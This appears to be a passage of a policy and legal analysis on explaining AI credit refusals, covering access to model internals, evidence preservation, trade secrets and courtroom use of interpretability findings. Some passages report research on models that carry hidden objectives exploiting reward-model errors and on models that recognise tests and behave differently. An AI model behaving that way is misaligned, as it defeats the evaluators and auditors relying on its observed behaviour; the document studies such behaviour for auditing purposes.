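Palod and colleagues conclude that ordinary explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are less discouraging. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 5, though this difference could easily be due to chance, with about 100 wrong answers per group. People who saw the argument still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Giving arguments on both sides worked better, which suggests that a refusal letter should include the strongest points in the applicant's favour, but a bank has little incentive to volunteer them.

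Participants in these experiments decide whether to accept the model's advice, but a refused applicant has no such choice because the bank has already acted on it. Misplaced trust can harm the applicant if a convincing letter stops them from appealing against a mistake. That letter would still score well in an experiment that measures only trust or satisfaction.

### A trial that measures appeals

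A useful trial would start with refusals that are known to be right or wrong. Researchers could plant errors, such as a misread payslip or an ignored letter, in half of a set of realistic loan files, and keep only the files that the model refuses. Each participant would act as one applicant, with that person's documents, and would earn money for getting a wrong refusal reversed. Appealing would take time and require a small fee, to discourage participants from appealing every refusal.

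Participants would receive one of several letters at random: a bare refusal, up to four principal reasons, a counterfactual, every reason found by rerunning the model, or a plain-language version of a mechanistic account. One group should get text of the same length with no real information. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues used a similar control in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) and found that empty text accounted for the rise in confidence that explanations produced. Their readers were language models, so the experiment needs repeating with people. Another group could be allowed to query the model a few times, as Huang and Grote suggest.

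The trial should record all four outcomes separately. Participants would rate how informed they felt and how fair the decision was, and predict the model's decisions on edited files. They would then decide whether to appeal, and reviewers who hadn't seen the letter would rule on the appeals they wrote. The most important figure is how much more often people appeal against wrong refusals than against right ones, because a letter that doubled both rates would mostly create extra work, and one that lowered both would benefit only the bank.

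This trial would need far more people than most of the studies so far. If 10% of wrongly refused participants won their appeal with the ordinary notice, detecting a rise to 15% would take about 700 wrongly refused people in each group. A bank could then repeat the trial with real applicants. Its officers would reconsider a random sample of refusals, whether or not the applicants had appealed, and the bank would follow up those who reapplied. If applicants win no more appeals with the mechanistic account than with the reasons found by rerunning the model, a bank would have little reason to put the mechanistic account in the letter, though an expert might still need it to check whether the letter is true.

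## Who has the access needed to produce a mechanistic explanation

An expert can check the bank's letter against the model only by examining the model's internals, and the bank usually can't arrange that access. The bank owes the explanation because it makes the decision, but the provider holds the weights. The bank uses the model through an API that takes in text and returns text, and the activations stay on the provider's machines.

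In CK's case, the data protection authority directed its order at the company that had calculated the score, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, not at the phone operator that refused her. A bank's applicant normally could not demand an explanation from the model's provider in the same way. Dun & Bradstreet Austria sold finished assessments of particular people, whereas a provider that runs a general model on a bank's instructions is normally a processor under the GDPR, meaning that it handles data on someone else's behalf, and it is the controller that owes the explanation. A scoring company that built its scores on a rented frontier model would have the same problem as the bank, since it would owe the explanation but not have the weights.

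### What each method needs

The table assumes a closed model, meaning one whose weights the provider keeps private.

| Method | What it needs | Who has that |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its reasons, or editing the file and rerunning | Text in, text out, and the same version of the model | The bank |
| Measuring how far each line of the file shifts the decision | Probabilities for "refuse" and "approve" | The bank, if the provider reveals them |
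| Probes, sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders | Activations, and computing power to train a second network | The provider |
| Ablation, patching, steering | The ability to change activations during a run | The provider |
| Attribution graphs | Weights, activations, and computing power to train transcoders for this version of the model | The provider |

An applicant could paste their own documents into the same public model, but without the bank's instructions to the model, they would learn little about the bank's decision. Academics mostly have the same access as any paying customer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an Anthropic programme that gives safety researchers $1,000 in credits, sometimes more, which pay for more queries but don't provide access to the model's activations.

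Token probabilities are worth more than they seem to be. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, explain why. The model scores a token $t$ by multiplying its final vector $z$ by a learned vector $u_t$, so that $\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C$. An outsider can't work out $C$, but it is the same for every token and cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

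$$\ell = \log P(\text{refuse}) - \log P(\text{approve}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{approve}})$$

Two probabilities therefore give the bank one exact measurement of the model's internal state, which is how strongly it favours "refuse". If the bank deletes the sentence about the employment gap and $\ell$ falls from 1.5 to 0.2 (invented numbers), the odds of refusal drop from about 4.5:1 to about 1.2:1. The sentence had a large effect, although refusal is still the more likely answer. A bank that sees only text would have to run both versions repeatedly and count the refusals. Telling a 60% chance of refusal from a 50% chance takes nearly 400 runs of each version.

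This is still one number out of thousands, and it doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Many customers can't get even that number. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their study because users can't get any token probabilities from either.

### Why auditors want more than answers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to retrain the model. Black-box auditors can't try every input, so they find only the failures they think to look for. They also can't tell whether an answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows which tests are coming can fix the model's answers to those tests without correcting the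 underlying fault.

The paper also compares ways to explain single decisions. Black-box methods can attribute a decision only to parts of the input, and they often fail to identify which parts caused it. White-box methods can in principle explain it through the concepts the model used between input and output.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what black-box access does well. Such access gives evidence about the actual system, whatever is inside, and the results are faithful to how that system would behave in use. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit and examines when auditors need more. For a refused loan, they probably don't often need more, because rerunning the system on an edited file is usually enough. The exceptions are disputes like the one over the applicant's postcode, and explanations that depend on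 an intermediate step that no edit to the file can isolate.

### What outside evaluators could reach in 2025 and 2026

The outsiders with the best access to closed models are the organisations that test them for dangerous capabilities before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the access eight companies gave them, and none of its entries lists access to activations. OpenAI let testers use GPT-5 for two to three weeks, including versions without safety filters or training to refuse. Google DeepMind allowed three to five weeks of black-box access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters off. xAI reported more than five weeks. The comparison found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

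The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promises outside evaluators "adequate" access and gives activations, gradients and token scores as examples. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code doesn't specify when each kind is necessary. They propose three levels of access and class white-box access as "more innovative", a step beyond current best practice. They also note that two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls outside access to model internals "highly limited" and says that even black-box access is at the developer's discretion.

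Developers use that discretion. The UK's AI Security Institute has described receiving in-depth access from Anthropic and OpenAI, including to tools that aren't public. But Anthropic released a model in September 2026 without giving it to the institute first, although comparable American organisations got it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If a government's own testers can lose access, an expert in a county court case has little assurance of getting it.

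Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues for access to activations on the grounds that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed such recognition in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read the activations found unspoken signs of it in 6.5%. A financial regulator who tested a bank's model on invented loan files would likewise want to know whether the model had taken them for real ones. Apollo Research, which sells evaluations and so has an interest in better access, asks that outsiders get whatever the developer's own evaluators used.

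All of these access arrangements are for evaluating a model as a whole, usually before release. None seems designed for an expert examining one applicant's case a year later.

### Models anyone can open

If the bank runs a model with public weights on its own machines, most of the access problem goes away. The bank can record the activations, and so can any expert it gives the file to. For some models, much of the preparation has already been done. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides free sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models, and anyone can draw attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. A bank that retrains the model on its own lending data would have to check that the public tools still work on it, and may need to train new ones.

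This is a real option for lending, which doesn't obviously require the most capable model. The option doesn't improve the methods, so the bank would still face all the problems with the truth and length of explanations that research on small open models has exposed, but it would hold the evidence itself.

A tempting shortcut is to keep the closed model for decisions and study an open one in its place. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether this is safe. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded how far each deletion moved the answer:

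$$\Delta \ell_i = \ell(\text{full text}) - \ell(\text{text without sentence } i)$$

They then compared models by $r^2$, which is 1 when a straight line predicts one model's numbers perfectly from the other's and 0 when it doesn't predict them at all. Between open and closed models, the median $r^2$ was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of the deletions. Over all pairs of models, deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the $r^2$ for those effects from 0.45 to 0.17. So an open model might well refuse the same applicant as a closed model, but because of a different line in the file.

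The models agree more on answers than on reasons partly because the questions have right answers that most of the models know. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", median agreement over all pairs was 0.50 on answers, hardly better than the 0.43 on reasons. A borderline loan has no agreed right answer, so the bank has less reason to expect different models to reach the same decision.

Similar internal workings don't guarantee similar reasons for a decision either. The open models' attention patterns were very similar, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but those patterns explained well under 1% of the variation in which sentences mattered.

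The stand-in, an open model called Qwen 2.5-14B, did best on easy cases. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, it correctly named the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time. On the other two-thirds of the questions, the stand-in was right 47% of the time. The models are older and the texts much shorter than a loan file, but the pattern suggests that a stand-in would be least reliable on the borderline refusals that people contest.

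### Rerunning a decision months later

Even a provider that wants to help may no longer have the evidence an expert needs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence from an AI system by how fast it disappears. Activations disappear first, because the hardware may overwrite them before the next request. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovering them afterwards as "largely aspirational". The text the model actually received disappears next, and is usually lost unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data last longest, but investigators outside the provider can seldom get access to them.

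Anyone who has the same weights, the exact input and the exact output can recompute a language model's activations, apart from small rounding differences, by running the recorded text through the model. The activations at each token depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point, so nobody needs to have saved them. Random sampling affects which tokens the model picks, but the record already shows those.

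Recomputing the activations from the text also requires far less storage than saving them. For a file of 20,000 tokens, a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer for each token (a made-up but plausible size) would produce about 40 gigabytes of activations at two bytes per number, while the text takes up around 100 kilobytes.

The record must be complete, including the bank's standing instructions, anything other software added to the prompt, and all of the model's reasoning before its recommendation, which some providers don't show to customers in full. The provider must also have kept the version of the weights that produced the recommendation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers may update or retire a model without saying so, and that an investigator usually can't verify that the model under test is the one that made the decision. They call for "model version attestation",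 a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an output to the exact model and settings behind it, and note that the AI Act doesn't define one.

A model can also become unavailable suddenly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026, after a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using them. The restrictions were temporary, but a bank that had used Fable 5 to refuse an applicant in the first week of June could not have rerun the file in the third week, even though it would still have been well within the month it had to answer.

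The AI Act will do more to preserve records of a system's operation than to give access to the model. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed both requirements to December 2027. The six-month minimum would be long enough for a prompt complaint, but CK's dispute ran for more than five years.

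### When the provider pleads trade secrets

Even if the weights and the record both survive, the company may refuse to disclose them because they are secret. Austrian law used to generally deny people access to their data where disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state can't decide the outcome in advance (paragraph 75).

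The company must instead give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all or part of it. Secrecy should not lead to a refusal to provide any information. Authority staff are bound by professional secrecy. The Vienna court had also pointed to the EU's trade secrets directive, which lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The directive covers lawsuits over stolen secrets, so it serves only as a model for cases like CK's.

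The ruling is better suited to a company that has a formula and is unwilling to disclose it than to the bank, which doesn't have the model's weights. No mechanistic account of the refusal exists until somebody pays to produce one. Since complexity is no excuse, a court could find the bank in breach, but that finding would not tell the applicant why the model refused.

American courts have assessed scores produced by secret methods under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds the state but not private lenders. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS score. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it worked. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis could at least check the answers about himself that went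 into the score. The court also set conditions, reproduced in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Judges must cite other factors that independently support the sentence, and any report containing a score must carry a written warning about its limitations.

A federal court in Texas was less tolerant a year later. Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model from the software company SAS and could dismiss those who scored badly. SAS kept its method secret from both the teachers and the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He thought the proper remedy was for the district to stop basing such decisions on a score nobody could verify, not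 for SAS to give up its secrets. The two sides settled before trial.

The difference is mostly in how much depended on the score. A sentencing judge had to have reasons independent of the score, while a teacher could lose a job because of it. The Houston district is also the closest match to the bank because it too makes decisions with a rented model it can't inspect. Applied to lending, the reasoning in the Houston case would let the provider keep its model secret but would not let the bank rely on it.

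### What European regulators can demand

The AI Act gives authorities several powers to inspect AI systems, none designed for access to a model's activations. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities can see the documentation and training data of a high-risk system. They can demand its source code only if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements and other tests have proved insufficient. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code, and appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can use this power to check compliance when the provider's documents aren't enough or to investigate systemic risks, neither of which covers explaining why one person was refused.

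Whether "source code" covers weights is open to argument. The Act expressly refers to a trained model's parameters in Annex VII, but that annex governs checks by outside certification bodies, and providers of credit systems do their own internal check instead.

Data protection law may reach further. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a supervisory authority obtain "all information necessary for the performance of its tasks" from the processor as well as the controller. Those tasks include handling an individual's complaint, so the authority could request information directly from the provider, not just the bank. It isn't settled whether the authority could also make the provider run a new analysis. Few data protection authorities would know how to analyze a model's weights if they obtained them.

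### Three ways to bridge the distance

The simplest proposal is for the provider to produce the explanation. It has the weights, the tools and the staff, and it would not have to share anything secret. The bank would send a reference number for the decision and receive an account of what drove it. No major provider appears to offer this for individual decisions, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard way for outsiders to request evidence from providers at all.

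A second approach gives outside experts access to the model without releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its parameters. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Alternatively, they could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants. The design needs care because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while in use and controls the release of results. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. The secure room would already be adequate for a test case or a discrimination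 suit, but it would cost far too much for thousands of ordinary refusals.

The bank could also negotiate a contract that fixes the model version and requires the developer to give notice before retiring it, keep the weights for as long as a complaint can arise, and rerun or analyse a past decision on request. It could cite Article 28 of the GDPR, which already requires a data processor's contract to include help, as far as possible, with people's requests to exercise their rights. From December 2027, Article 25 of the AI Act will require suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the technical access that the system's provider needs in order to comply. A bank that builds its own loan assessor on a general model could count as that provider. A small bank has little leverage over a frontier developer, so standard terms set by a regulator would probably achieve more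 than negotiation.

The contract seems like the best place to start, because neither the provider nor an outside expert can analyse a decision without a preserved model and a complete record.

The provider would still be explaining its own product, and its interest in the answer varies. It has little reason to care whether an employment gap or a low income led to one rejection, but a finding that its model marks people down for their ethnicity could lose it customers everywhere. Good faith doesn't guarantee a well-supported account either. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk from automating research. Using non-public material, METR found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. To its credit, Anthropic had given METR that material, but readers of the report alone would have had a harder time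 finding the weakness.

An outsider can test part of a provider's explanation without seeing inside the model. The provider should have to predict how edits to the applicant's file will change the result, and the bank or a regulator can then run the edited files. A false explanation that makes the right predictions would pass this test, so an independent expert should also repeat a random sample of the analyses in a secure room. If one explanation in ten were wrong and the expert could recognise a wrong one, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of containing at least one. If one in fifty were wrong, the chance would be 64%. Sampling keeps the provider careful, but it doesn't help an applicant whose explanation is wrong unless she can also ask for hers to be checked.

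## Whether courts and regulators could use mechanistic findings as expert evidence

A mechanistic account that no applicant could follow might still be useful to a judge, an opposing expert or a regulator. Courts regularly hear testimony from engineers and doctors on matters that lay people can't check, and they have rules for deciding when to admit it.

The refused applicant thinks the model treated her postcode as a sign of race, while the bank thinks the model treated it as a sign of falling house prices. Suppose her expert has had access to the weights and presents two findings. The first is an attribution graph with a strong path from the postcode to "refuse" through a group of features that the expert has labelled "mostly Black neighbourhood". The second is an ablation in which the expert switches off that group and the model approves the loan.

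### What a federal judge has to decide first

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Under *Rule 702* (2023) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

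Judges used to ask mainly whether scientists in the field accepted the principles behind the evidence. Now, as the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains, they must decide for themselves whether the principles are reliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for them to consider, none decisive on its own: testing, peer review, error rate, standards and general acceptance.

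Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets a lower bar for expert testimony than it may seem to. According to the rule's official notes, courts reject expert testimony only in exceptional cases, and a party has to show that its expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. Two experts who use competing methods can both testify. But a 2023 amendment emphasized that an opinion must stay within what the method can support, because many courts had been wrongly leaving that question to juries.

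### The graph and the ablation under *Daubert*

There is no settled case law on attribution graphs, so a judge would have to work from the general factors.

Both findings are testable. The ablation is already a test, and anyone with the same weights and the same file can repeat it by switching off the same features and seeing whether the refusal goes away. An expert can check the graph's predictions in the same way. However, the path is evidence about race only if the label is right, and the label is somebody's summary of the texts on which those features were active. *Daubert* contrasts theories that others can challenge objectively with a "subjective, conclusory approach". Anthropic's researchers described the simplifications in their diagrams as subjectively determined, and the bank's lawyer would certainly cite that description to challenge the evidence.

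Ablation has a stronger peer-review record than attribution graphs. Kevin Wang and colleagues relied on interventions of this kind to identify their circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, which they published at a leading machine learning conference. Anthropic published its two main papers on attribution graphs itself. However, other groups have since publicly replicated the attribution-graph method, and those replications should be more useful to a judge than a referee's report.

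The error rate is the weakest point for both attribution graphs and the ablation. No published figure for attribution graphs measures how often the cause a graph identifies is the wrong one. The figures measure other things, such as how much of the influence runs through readable features, or how often researchers learned anything from a graph. Rerunning the ablation gives nearly the same numbers, so it has almost no measurement error, but nobody knows how often experts draw the wrong conclusion from one. Under the 2023 note, a judge considering forensic testimony should where possible receive an estimate of the error rate, and an expert whose method is subjective should not claim certainty.

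Researchers have common practices but no agreed standard protocol. The applicant's expert chose the transcoder, how heavily to prune the graph and which features to group together. The expert also chose whether the ablation would substitute zero or a typical value. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, that choice determined whether some models could still give valid answers.

Researchers generally accept ablation as a way to show that a component matters, and many use attribution graphs to form hypotheses that they then test. But courts also consider whether a field is known to reach reliable results for the type of opinion the expert would give. Interpretability is not known for reliably explaining why a model refused one particular applicant. The expert must also account for obvious alternative explanations, including the one on which the bank bases its whole defence.

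A judge could reasonably let the expert testify that the refusal depended on these features in this file, and use the graph to illustrate that testimony. The judge could also exclude testimony that the model refused her because of race, on the ground that there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and that opinion.

### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output presented without an expert. A bank employee could testify that the model, when prompted to explain why an application was refused, gave low income as the reason. The employee could also submit a natural language autoencoder's description of the model's activations without knowing how reliable that description was.

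The federal committee responsible for the evidence rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would hold machine-generated output to the standards of Rule 702 if a human witness would need to be an expert to say the same thing. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

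The rule has since stalled. The committee rewrote it in May 2026 but chose to hear from technical experts before taking it further (Judge Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 that would consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

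It is unclear how urgent the problem is. A witness quoted in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI output was already reaching courts without one, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because the witness's finding covers only generative AI, and the committee's example is facial recognition, which isn't generative.

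The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The employee's account of the model's reasons would then be inadmissible unless a hearsay exception applied. The committee doubts that the existing rule covers AI statements, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

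According to the redraft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should in most cases find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. The party offering the output can overcome this with an expert who describes how developers trained the system and with studies that show a low error rate. Furman's committee would thus accept a good track record in place of an explanation of the mechanism. The same exception could apply to interpretability tools. A judge who can't follow how an autoencoder produces its descriptions might still admit those descriptions if studies showed that they were nearly always true, though at present they contain too many false details.

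### From an intervention to a conclusion

The analytical gap in the applicant's case is also a scientific problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no general procedure for inferring a mechanism from an experimental result. An ablation shows that a component is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, but it doesn't show the component's causal role, meaning what the component does.

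The features that the applicant's file activated might well represent race, but they might instead represent her address in general. In that case, switching them off would have stopped the model from using any information about the area, including falling house prices, and the refusal would still have disappeared.

Hu and colleagues base their warnings partly on neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, which made the region look more important than it was. In language models, switching off a component can also make it look less important than it was, because other components compensate, as when other heads took over the copying in GPT-2. The amount of compensation varies with the input. An expert who switched off the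 race features and still got a refusal therefore couldn't conclude that race had played no part.

Their proposal is a set of principles, which researchers can apply repeatedly and in any order. For the refused loan, they amount to six questions:

- Would the result change if the expert measured it differently, for example by setting the features to an average instead of zero?
- Are features the right thing to examine, or would single neurons or a pattern across many neurons explain the refusal better?
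- Does the model use the information about race, or only represent it?
- What job do the features do?
- How do the parts with different jobs depend on one another?
- Which parts of the account survive a reworded file, a new transcoder or a different version of the model?

To establish what the features represent, the expert should state the hypothesis in advance and derive predictions that the rival account doesn't share. If the features represent race, switching them off should also help an applicant whose surname is the only indication of her race, and it should leave the model's estimate of her house's value roughly unchanged. An ablation that removed all information about the address would fail the second prediction because it would change that estimate.

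An experiment on mice shows why dependencies between parts matter too. When researchers silenced a movement-planning region on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but it didn't recover in time when they silenced both sides. Each side could evidently preserve the plan and restore it to the other. Similarly, if a model had two sufficient grounds for a refusal, an expert who switched off only one might wrongly conclude that it played no part.

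The paper reports no new experiments and allows a single study to answer only some of the questions. It also provides no way to measure how strongly a set of answers supports a conclusion, which a court would want. For now, litigants would probably use it as an outline for cross-examining the other side's expert.

### Grading rival explanations

If both sides' experts testify, the court has to choose between two finished explanations of the model's decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer criteria for that choice in *Evaluating Explanations*. They cite a case in which two research teams produced seemingly valid accounts of how the same model did the same task, but with contradictory mechanisms.

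Their framework collects "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. To be valid at all, a mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable and must trace causes step by step. For choosing between valid ones, Ayonrinde and Jaburi put most weight on simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They define the last two as follows:

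$$\text{Fruit}(E) = P(x_I \mid E), \qquad hv(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

Here $E$ is the explanation, $x_T$ is the data its author fitted it to, $x_I$ is data the author didn't have, and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise $hv$.

Suppose both experts predict the model's decisions on 20 new files, and each account gives a 70% probability to every outcome it predicts. In this invented example, the race account is right 18 times and the house-price account 12 times. The results are $(0.7/0.3)^6$, or about 161, times more probable on the race account. The bank's expert could improve the fit of the house-price account by adding that the model uses house prices except in six named districts, but each exception makes the account more complex and so lowers its score.

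This suits a court because it rewards predictions made before the test. Simplicity is a less reliable guide for a single decision. If a refusal came from 200 small cues, a short false account that predicted nearly as well could rank above the true one. By the framework's criteria, current methods often neglect simplicity and the ability to connect separate observations. Compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a guarantee about a model's performance, are a promising approach by the same criteria.

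### Planting the answer

Neither set of criteria supplies an error rate. To measure one, researchers need cases where someone already knows the answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, from Anthropic and partner organisations, built such a case for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, including exploiting those systems' mistakes. They then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling the teams how it had been trained.

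Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the model's hidden objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The winners had the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so their success is weaker support for internal access than it looks. An expert in a lending case would be unlikely to get the training data. The later test of natural language autoencoders used a model with the same sort of hidden motive but withheld the training data, and its automated auditor succeeded at most 15% of the time.

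Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, and all the attempts were on one model. More importantly for a court, no team examined a model with nothing planted in it, so the experiment couldn't show how often auditors report a hidden objective that isn't there. The chance that a finding of racial influence is true depends heavily on such false alarms:

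$$P(\text{race mattered} \mid \text{finding}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + a\,(1-p)}$$

If race mattered in 5% of the refusals examined, and a method catches 80% of those but wrongly reports an influence in 10% of the others, only about 30% of its findings of racial influence are correct. If the false alarm rate falls to 1%, about 81% are correct. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 refusals in which race is known to have played no part and get no false alarms.

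An error rate measured on planted cases is probably too low for biases that nobody planted. Researchers usually plant an objective in a separate round of training, which may leave a more distinct trace than a bias picked up from billions of ordinary documents. Auditors who know that something is there also keep looking until they find it. Finally, people can plant only the biases they have thought of, but a real bias might be spread across fifty details that each count slightly against Black applicants.

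Another reason false alarms are difficult to measure is that nobody can be sure an ordinary model is free of the problem being tested for, so an apparent false alarm might be a real finding. Researchers could partly avoid this by using loan refusals that stay the same when they change the applicant's name, postcode and other signs of race, though a bias may work through signs they didn't vary. Under the draft note to Rule 707, a court would consider whether anyone had validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case. A test on objectives planted in a chat model would be weak validation for a method used to explain a loan decision.

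### Findings as leads for a supervisor

A 30% chance that race mattered is far too low to find against a bank, but it is six times the supervisor's starting estimate of 5%, which is a good reason to look further. The supervisor could compare postcodes with similar house prices but different racial makeup, request approval rates and internal emails, and ask why the bank gave the model postcodes. If the lead turns out to be false, the supervisor mainly loses some staff time.

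A supervisor can also look for patterns across many files without having to explain any one refusal. Steering experiments by two Bank of England researchers show that some supervisory staff already have the skills.

*Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), by Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu of the company Lexsi Labs, proposes using mechanistic findings as evidence in audits, certification and insurance. In its hypothetical example, a regulator traces a model's circuits to confirm that the model's decision rules comply with discrimination law. The example assumes a model built with circuits that people can trace, and today's frontier models are not built that way.

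They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence. In lending, this would most likely be a bank's report that its graphs contain no features for race. A missing feature is poor evidence that race had no influence, so a supervisor who accepted the report might close an inquiry that approval rates alone would have justified.

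### The graph that suits the client

The bank can commission many graphs and show the court only one. Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of wrongly blaming house prices. If ten analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Analyses of the same refusal would overlap, so the real figure should be lower. But the bank could still, without being dishonest, try several defensible transcoders and pruning levels and prefer the clearest result. The applicant's side could do the same if it had the money and the access. Both might find what they wanted, since different circuits can fit the same behaviour equally well.

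American procedure makes discarded graphs hard to detect. In federal civil cases, a party generally doesn't have to reveal the work of an expert it consulted but won't call as a witness. Letting a judge inspect the model's weights in private wouldn't help either, because the weights don't contain the graphs.

Before either expert sees the refused file, the two could agree on the method, including the transcoder, the pruning level, the controls and the result that would count against each side. They could then give the court a log of every run. Alternatively, the judge could appoint a single expert, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. Federal judges also have this power but seldom use it. An appointed expert has no client to please, but would still need the provider's cooperation and would cost far more than most disputed loans are worth.
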